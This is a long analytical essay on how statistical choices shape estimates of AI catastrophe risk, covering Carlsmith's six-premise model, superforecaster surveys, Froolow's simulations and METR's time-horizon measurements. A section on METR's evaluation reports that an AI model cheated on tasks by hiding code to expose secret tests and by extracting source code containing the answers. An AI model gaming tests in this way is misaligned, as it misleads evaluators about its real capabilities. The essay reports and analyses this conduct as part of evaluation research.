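| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians for the premises multiply to 1%, although two of the three forecasters put the total at 9%. If C had answered 90% for both premises, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, and the median total would still have been 9%.

The superforecasters' answers show both patterns. In September 2022 the product of the medians (0.9%) was about three times the median of the totals they stated. In May 2023 it was about a fifth of that median. A reader who saw only the six medians would conclude that the group's estimate of the risk had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, whereas the stated totals suggest that it had about tripled. The choice of summary can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule.

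#### Checking the spreadsheet

A public spreadsheet lists each superforecaster's answers from September 2022, and recalculating the medians from it reproduces all seven. The medians exclude answers entered as text, such as "Less than .5%". Including that answer would lower the disempowerment median from 13.5% to 12%. Carlsmith edited some entries after discussing them with Good Judgment, and he disclosed the changes. One forecaster gave separate answers for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Another forecaster's original data gave 0.01% on several questions, and Carlsmith replaced those entries with answers that he thought better matched the forecaster's written review.

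Nobody can repeat the check for May 2023, because the spreadsheet gives only the group's medians for that round. Between the two rounds, the disempowerment median fell from 13.5% to 5%, and the catastrophe median from 76.5% to 40%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the medians fell because the discussion changed people's minds or because the newcomers were more sceptical.

Some of the September answers are also inconsistent. One superforecaster gave a total of 5% with premises that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with premises that multiply to 0.4%. They put the last premise at 6% and 10%, close to their totals. They may have thought they were estimating the overall chance of an existential catastrophe, rather than the chance that permanent disempowerment would be one if it happened. Across the group, eleven people put this premise at 75% or more and seven put it at 20% or less. Either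 moral disagreement or misunderstanding could explain this split, and a conversation with each forecaster might have settled which it was.

### The 6% answer to a different question

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) exists by 2070. On that assumption, they estimated a 6% chance that humanity loses control of it and, by 2200, either goes extinct or has its future potential drastically curtailed.

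This looks six times more pessimistic than their 1%, but the two questions differ in several ways:

- The 6% assumes that AGI arrives, whereas the 1% allows for the possibility that no APS system ever does.
- The deadline for the catastrophe is 2200 instead of 2070, which leaves another 130 years for things to go wrong.
- The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, but the chance of APS systems by then at 80%, so they considered AGI a much higher bar.
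- The 6% covers any loss of control over AGI, whether or not it follows the six steps.

Multiplying 6% by their 40% estimate for AGI gives about 2.4%, and the later deadline could easily account for the rest of the difference. The wording may also have had an effect. To measure it, Good Judgment would have needed to ask about the same outcome by the same date, once in six steps and once directly.

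### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that splitting a catastrophe into many steps makes it seem less likely than it is. Yudkowsky had made this objection in *the multiple stage fallacy* to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance of passing them all.

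Trump's odds partway through the race are better evidence that 2% was too low than his eventual success, which could have been an unlikely event. By late March 2016 he had passed four stages, and according to *multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver had put each of the last two stages at 50% at best, or at most 25% for both. He had apparently not imagined how strong a candidate would look after passing the first four. A passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) explains that people find it hard to change their beliefs far enough when the earlier successes are only hypothetical.

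The same problem could affect an estimate of AI risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of three safeguards has an 80% chance of failing in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. If we don't know which world we are in, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three fail is 26%. If the first one fails, the world is probably careless, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. If that fails too, the chance for the third is about 76%. The cyber model had a similar problem when some attackers were good at both running malware and evading detection.

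Two other biases could push the result down. People may hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 95% or 99%, so every extra premise lowers the product. A catastrophe may also happen without one of the premises being true. Carlsmith discussed all three problems in the original report and accepted that the last one applied to his estimate.

Carlsmith's main reply was that short arguments have problems too. If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, asking for its probability in a single question can hide that and make the estimate too high. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true. His three-premise version still gave about 5%, although he admitted this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

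Soares thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right, and would have split survival into its requirements instead. If survival depends on six things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of surviving is 26%. An author can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by listing what it requires. Both lists can be accurate, but an estimate that changes a lot depending on which list is used is not very reliable.

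The reviews contain some evidence of the effect. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, although his answers to the six premises multiply to 44%. But hesitation about high probabilities cannot explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, because they gave higher answers than he did to the first three premises. Failure to imagine the earlier steps is a better candidate explanation. A forecaster who pictured today's governments responding to a rogue AI system might well say 5% for disempowerment, but the question was about governments that had already let such systems do a trillion dollars of damage. Good Judgment added a survey question asking forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction. This was a sensible check, but it depends on forecasters noticing their own bias.

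### Why Carlsmith moved little

After the superforecasters' results came out, Carlsmith said he had changed his view somewhat, but not heavily. He found few of their written arguments persuasive. He was also unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had likewise kept to higher estimates than superforecasters did.

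The doubt about track records is reasonable, since skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to 2070. But it applies to Carlsmith too, who has no record on such questions. His first reason is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledged, good forecasters may do better mainly by giving each consideration the right weight, a skill that might not show in their written arguments. He also accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least a little less worried.

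Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise, because whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record counts for little. This is a fair objection to the superforecasters' 40%, but even with his own 95% for the sixth premise, their May 2023 answers to the first five give a total of about 0.5%, a tenth of the estimate he published in 2021.

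## The six-premise model rerun with distributions and a different structure

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters each gave a single number for every premise. Froolow, a health economist who writes under that pseudonym, kept the whole spread of opinion. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), he estimated the risk that AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe at about 1.6%, and argued that it is more likely than not to be below 3%. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at 15% if someone builds AGI. The fund regarded moving its estimate below 7% or above 35% as a major change.

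### From 42 people's answers to 1.6%

Froolow looked for other models that set out their steps and gave each a probability, but found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He kept six steps and adapted them to the contest by assuming that someone invents AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and excluding catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

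| Step, if someone invents AGI | Everyone | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
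| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The two groups differ most on disempowerment. Giving everyone the experts' answer to this step would raise the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over halfway to the experts' 29.6%. Froolow, however, thought this step explained almost all of the difference between the groups' totals.

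He was open about the survey's faults. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and people who wanted to give a range could enter only one number. He also changed answers of 100% to 99%, because a certain event has infinite odds. He left answers of 99.9% alone, so they counted as more certain than answers of 100%.

For the simulation, Froolow borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His spreadsheet did the following:

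1. It picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random.
2. It did the same for each of the other five questions, usually landing on a different person each time.
3. It multiplied the six answers.
4. It repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow explained that a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. He calculated the headline figure by averaging the 5,000 products with the geometric mean of odds, which is very sensitive to extremely low values.

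Froolow attributed the gap between 18.7% and 1.6% to uncertainty that earlier authors had ignored. Figures he later gave in reply to commenters show how much also depends on the type of average:

| Procedure | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then average | 1.6% | 9.65% |
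| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Random mixing barely changes the arithmetic mean. When draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the simulation had to return roughly 9.7%. The geometric mean of odds behaves differently because differences near 0% and 100% count for more. Answers close to 100% pull it up on single questions, but most of the products are small, and the smallest ones pull it down.

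### What happens if the steps move together

Picking each answer from a different person assumes that the steps are unrelated. The following invented example has three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%:

| Steps at 90% | Risk | Share of cases if steps vary independently | Share if they vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| Two | 8.1% | 3 in 8 | none |
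| One | 0.9% | 3 in 8 | none |
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

The mean risk is 12.5% if the steps vary independently and 36.5% if they vary together. The geometric mean of odds rises less, from 3.2% to 4.9%. The share of cases below 10% falls from seven in eight to half.

The survey shows a similar pattern. Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow had already called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". After this comparison, he estimated that mixing different people's answers might have cut the result by about half. He did not think this was fatal, since people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more.

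He also published a table of correlations between the questions. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment question, but he considered the assumption of independence reasonable. The figures in another of his replies make independence harder to accept. Five respondents gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, so three people supplied 10 of the 19 very low answers. If those 19 answers had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents, we would expect fewer than one person to have three or more.

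Whether to preserve this pattern depends on its cause. If some people are simply optimistic about every question, mixing their answers with other people's removes a bias. But a respondent may have a coherent reason to expect all the steps to be unlikely, for example that AI will progress slowly enough for people to correct each mistake. Mixing then produces forecasts that combine an answer based on slow progress with another based on sudden leaps.

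The claim about 3% may still hold if the steps are dependent. In the three-step example, half the cases fall below 3% whether the steps vary independently or together. The 1.6% figure, which is the geometric mean of odds, is more fragile. When a commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth for each question, and the figure rose to about 7%. He agreed that this was an important limitation he had overlooked.

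He had run other checks before publishing. The share of simulated cases below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40% when he used only the self-described experts' answers, or when he used adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Merging the six steps into four hardly changed the geometric mean. All of these checks still drew the answers independently, so none tested the independence assumption, which commenters doubted most.

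### Which average should guide a decision

For the contest, Froolow's result was striking only with the average that gave a risk of 1.6%, far below the Future Fund's 7% threshold. The other average gave 9.65%, which was within the range the fund already considered plausible.

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but not on the contest, argued for the arithmetic mean with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet earns $5 on average:

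0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse a profitable bet.

Another commenter pointed out that the simulation's results rule out 1.6% as the overall risk. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk.

Froolow replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that no single average was the point of the essay. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% annual chance of fire, then learning from a builder that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance and all others have 1%. The buyer should sell or rewire a Smith house but can skip the expensive insurance on any other, so he should first find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Froolow wanted funders to spend more on learning whether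 the risk from AI is high or low, especially whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over.

This is a good argument for research, but it does not support using 1.6%. A homeowner who cannot find out who did the wiring still faces a 10% risk this year. The commenter who proposed the bet suggested using the geometric mean to pool opinions about each step, and the arithmetic mean when acting on the resulting distribution. Froolow was unsure whether his simulated products still counted as forecasts. Nobody in the survey had made most of those forecasts, which weakens the case for treating them as opinions to pool.

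#### The same uncertainty with the steps reversed

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. Users set a slider for each premise, compare their answers with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and choose how much weight to give each reviewer. They can also replace each number with a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. In one such run, the overall probability had a 10% chance of exceeding 17% and a 5% chance of exceeding 27%.

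The project also repeated Froolow's experiment, starting with Carlsmith's own 5% estimate and gradually widening the uncertainty about each premise while keeping its median fixed. The median total fell to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved.

The MTAIR team concluded that the apparent fall in AI risk was an illusion, although the same method had worked for alien civilisations. Astronomers wanted to know the chance that the galaxy is empty, which an average number of civilisations doesn't show. If a coin toss decides whether the galaxy has 10 billion civilisations or none, the average is 5 billion, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%. Carlsmith's model already produces a probability, so the possible values can be averaged to give the overall risk. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%.

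The problem is easier to see if survival, instead of catastrophe, requires all three steps in the three-step example. The arithmetic is the same, but the chance of survival is below 10% in seven cases out of eight, so the risk is above 90%. Someone using Froolow's reasoning could conclude that we probably live in a high-risk world. The MTAIR team thought analysts should be uncertain about which framing is right, and suggested comparing a model of each kind.

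### Adding time to the model

Froolow wrote a second essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, in which he changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's premises cover whether each step happens by 2070, but not the order in which other events might interrupt them. If researchers solve alignment in 2050, they prevent a takeover that would otherwise have come in 2055. Froolow therefore turned the model into a race between three outcomes:

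- **An out-of-control AI catastrophe**, which still has to pass through the steps from the survey.
- **A complete solution to alignment**, which cuts the risk of losing control to zero.
- **An unrelated catastrophe**, such as a pandemic, a permanent dictatorship or the deliberate use of AI to kill people.

He drew the dates for an AI catastrophe and for solving alignment from respondents' answers, and took the risks of a permanent dictatorship and of disasters such as pandemics from published estimates. He then ran the simulation thousands of times and recorded which outcome came first. He fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, because another outcome came first in nearly a third of the cases that the version without timing had counted as AI catastrophes.

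The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median for solving alignment was 2060, so if the model had used only the medians, alignment would always have been solved a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected it to be solved strictly before a catastrophe, including most of those who thought anyone could solve it within a century.

The drop of 3.1 percentage points overstates the improvement in humanity's prospects. Froolow acknowledged that quite a lot of the missing risk had moved to other disasters, such as a pandemic that destroys the world before AI does. The starting point of 9.8% is close to the arithmetic mean from his first survey analysis and six times that essay's headline figure of 1.6%. Someone who read only the headline figures, 1.6% and 6.7%, might think that adding time had quadrupled the risk, when it had lowered the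 estimate from 9.8%.

In his sensitivity analysis, Froolow moved the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070, which roughly halved the risk because researchers had longer to work on alignment. He calculated that each year of delay would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support that figure. In another version, a reliable test for misalignment could prevent a catastrophe before anyone had fully solved alignment. This lowered the risk further, but he left it out of his main results because he did not feel he understood the technical details well enough.

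The main version still assumes that alignment happens all at once and works perfectly. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that a partial solution would persuade companies to release systems they would otherwise have held back. Froolow said his model was better suited than Carlsmith's to a question in which dates matter, but not better in general.

### Redrawing the steps

MTAIR held a workshop on its model with a group of research fellows, who questioned several of the steps themselves:

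- They wanted to split the alignment premise in two, separating the chance that someone builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one. Developers might also notice the misalignment and decide not to deploy the system.
- They found the trillion dollars of damage an awkward stage for some scenarios. An AI system might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it power legally. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence counted as damage.
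- They thought "advanced capability" was too vague, and suggested measuring skills such as hacking or spreading propaganda separately.
- They pointed out that aligned systems might already exist when a misaligned one appears, and might help defend against it. A forecaster judging the later premises has to average over worlds with and without such help.

The fellows also suggested giving the Carlsmith model no more weight than the "outside view", which judges a prediction by how similar predictions have turned out. The Analytica version lets users combine the two, and its default settings had favoured Carlsmith's steps. The fellows thought those steps were biased towards optimism, but did not want to replace them with a model biased the other way.

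Some of these changes would make the model longer, but the MTAIR team also considered a shorter version that merged the six premises into three. The workshop's notes do not include a rerun with any of the proposed changes, so it is hard to tell which would matter most. Splitting the alignment premise would show whether forecasters had already allowed for developers noticing a problem. If they had, the split might hardly change the total.

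#### Grossi's criticism of linear models

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises a different model with similar arithmetic, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The model describes four ways humanity might survive: scientists hit a technical barrier, society bans the research, powerful AI turns out to be aligned, or people manage to detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%.

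Grossi argues that 50% is too high for the last layer, oversight, because people would probably use AI to oversee AI. Suppose half of the possible success of oversight depends on aligned systems. That half disappears once alignment has failed, which leaves oversight with a 25% chance of working:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Doom is now 50% more likely, though Grossi calls the increase "roughly 33%". Grossi then divides oversight into three equal parts instead: methods that need aligned systems, methods that need a successful ban, and methods that need neither. Only the last part can still work once alignment and the ban have failed. That leaves a third of the original 50% and raises the probability of doom to 10.4%.

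The original formula already uses the probability that oversight works if alignment has failed, as Grossi acknowledges. A forecaster who thought carefully about that probability before answering 50% would have no reason to change the answer. The calculation shows the effect of answering 50% out of ignorance and forgetting that some of the safeguards are no longer available.

Grossi also doubts that anyone can put a number on survival routes that nobody has thought of. Adding one such route with a 50% chance of working halves the risk to about 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to about 0.4%. Unknown connections between the routes could push the risk back up. Any total therefore depends on a judgment about what the model omits, and Grossi sees no sensible basis for expressing that judgment even as a range.

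Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an alarming accident leads governments to restrict AI research and funding dries up, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People then have to control it with outdated methods. A forecaster could allow for this when estimating the chance that oversight works after a ban has failed, but would have to distinguish a ban that failed from one that nobody tried. The four-layer model treats both as the same failure.

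## METR's time horizons under alternative statistical choices

A time horizon is a measurement of an existing AI model, whereas the inputs to Carlsmith's model were opinions about events that have not happened. But METR has to fit a statistical curve to its test results to get a time horizon, and small changes to the curve can move the result by hours. Risk claims based on the horizon then change too. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 partly because its horizon lay between 75 and 350 minutes, and *AI 2027* extrapolated horizons to predict when AI would automate coding.

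METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. METR staff have also tried alternative statistical choices and published the results.

### From test results to hours

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR timed most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relied mainly on experts' or researchers' estimates. An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt pass or fail. METR gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a single task, instead of nine times.

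METR predicts the AI model's chance of success, p, from the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, because a task of length h makes the exponent zero and p one half. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time gives:

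80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a fictitious AI model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the slope makes a large difference to everything else:

| Slope (β) | 80% horizon | Predicted failures on one-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 1 in 23 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 in 481 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 1 in 230,000 |

The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. Writing for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper notes that better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve.

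A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an AI model can work alone for two hours. The model usually finishes such a task much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

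### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised a measure of fit minus a penalty proportional to β², where β is the slope. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty favoured slopes close to zero, which there was no good reason to expect.

Every curve came out slightly too flat, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose an AI model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, and METR has few longer tasks to test it on. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 reaches 50% at 9 hours 20 minutes, while one with a slope of 0.6 reaches it at about 16 hours 25 minutes. The flatter curve also shortens the 80% horizon, from 2 hours 20 minutes to about 1 hour 40 minutes. For a weak model that completes 30% of four-hour tasks, the flatter curve shortens the 50% horizon from about 1 hour 43 minutes to 58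 minutes.

METR's correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. METR then published a note on 20 March on how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Most of the note's examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

#### Why a better record can lower the estimate

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The note changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve. The model's record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

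The logistic curve predicts very few failures on easy tasks. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of 8 hours, it predicts one failure in 481 attempts at one-minute tasks. If an AI model instead fails one attempt in 50, perhaps by misreading an instruction, a steep curve fits poorly because the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The procedure therefore flattens the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve can be steeper. The published horizons imply that the slope for Opus 4.6 rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9.

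The failures were real, so 9 hours is not a corrected estimate. But results on one-minute tasks can change an estimate about ten-hour tasks by a quarter, which is worrying. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, probably because its time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR had little data to constrain its curve for long tasks.

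### Changing the curve, the tasks and the human times

The note also reports results for curves that allow for an occasional careless mistake. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, some approach 100% more slowly, and others, such as a rolling average of nearby tasks, assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon.

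The author compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. It gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR had originally made the mistake of pulling the slopes towards zero, when pulling them towards their average would have improved the predictions.

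#### Dropping the public tasks

METR keeps most of its 228 tasks private, but the instructions and solutions for 34 are public, so AI developers might have trained their models on them. Excluding these 34 tasks raises or lowers the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A few machine-learning research tasks account for nearly all of this. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. The author therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. That is plausible but, like several conclusions in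 METR's evaluation of GPT-5, it depends partly on a company's assurance.

#### Errors in the human times

The difficulty scale is uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks rated longest are ranked there because someone overestimated their length, which probably makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

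Capping every task at 8 hours reduces recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. A second method corrects for errors in the task lengths by adding artificial noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. If doubling the noise lengthens a horizon by half, removing it should shorten the horizon by a third. This method lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the correction is very rough, because in individual simulations doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

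METR averages the professionals' times with a geometric mean. According to METR, an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. METR also ignores attempts that the professionals gave up on, often for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would lengthen the measured times.

The March note gives these sizes for the main sources of uncertainty:

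| Source | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Included in the published intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Usually small; Opus 4.6 down 40% | Down for most recent models |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps up 20%, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |
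| More complex models | Not estimated | Not estimated |

### How much the choices matter

The note's author thinks that task selection is a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within the published intervals. METR obtains those intervals by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data and refits the curve each time.

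METR's intervals are wide enough that an alternative estimate can differ greatly from the headline figure and still fall inside them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Dropping the public tasks and correcting for errors in task lengths gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the headline figure but still inside the interval. Most of the alternatives also lower the estimate, so a reader who needs one number for Opus 4.6 should probably use something below 12 hours.

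David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". For Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The time-horizon author says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 supports the view that the tasks matter most. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the same AI models with the larger suite. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new doubling time was within the old estimate's interval, but the two suites share many tasks, so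 their results should have been closer than those from two unrelated suites.

Errors in a single horizon matter less to a forecaster than errors in the trend. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 7 hours 11 minutes and 11 hours 59 minutes equals about three months of progress. An error that affects all models equally does not change the doubling time. But the errors METR found are largest for the newest models, and such errors can make progress seem to speed up. Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this jump was real.

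### When the AI model cheats

In June 2026, how METR scored cheating had a much larger effect on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

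| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR believes that instructions influence how often a model cheats, so the wording of the task may also affect the result.

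The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A similar adjustment for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only about doubled the estimate. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 24 equals about 18 months of progress. METR trusted none of the three figures and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

### What outsiders did with the open data

At the end of 2025, a critic who examined METR's original data found only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range where most of that year's frontier progress had occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it had failed all six of the two- to four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. METR had also published the subjects of its tasks, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar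 tasks, even unintentionally.

The same critic suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically, having recovered much the same trend from only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves give the same trend. Another reader added that the curve cannot determine when a better model comes out. These replies are more convincing than the criticism, because the choice of curve changes the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of only about 1.5, while Lee's figures rise by a factor of more than 1,400, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

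In April 2026, other critics asked why METR had not simply paid for more long tasks. METR's staff agreed that the shortage was a problem, and one said the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could accurately measure. But they said money was not the only obstacle. Several researcher-years had gone into measuring how long humans take on the existing tasks, and those measurements were still incomplete. METR had built one new set of long tasks with the research organisation Epoch AI, but AI models had apparently mastered part of it before it was finished.

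These critics also made mistakes. They thought the 98% success rate of Opus 4.6 on the 82 shortest tasks added almost no information, although METR had already shown that failures on short tasks could add three hours to the horizon. They also claimed that METR had never tested AI models inside the companies' own coding tools. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that METR had done so and found no significant difference. Because the discussion was public, both sides' errors were easy to find.

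#### A reanalysis that rebuilt the model

METR fits each AI model separately, treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, and then fits a trend to the resulting horizons. Another outside analyst estimated everything together with an item response model, a method from educational testing that scores students and exam questions at the same time. In this analysis, tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

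The analyst then tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time. All four fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, and one levelled off so early that it almost never reached a one-month horizon. A METR author objected that results going back to 2019 would not fit some of these shapes. The analyst added the older data, and the four still fit about equally well. The assumed shape can matter much more to forecasts of months-long horizons than any choice in METR's March note.

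The reanalysis also showed that "80% success" can mean an 80% chance of completing either a task of average difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose an AI model succeeds 98% of the time on easy one-hour tasks, 80% on average ones and 20% on hard ones. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random one-hour task is only 66%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the analyst calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for average tasks and 48 seconds for random ones, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

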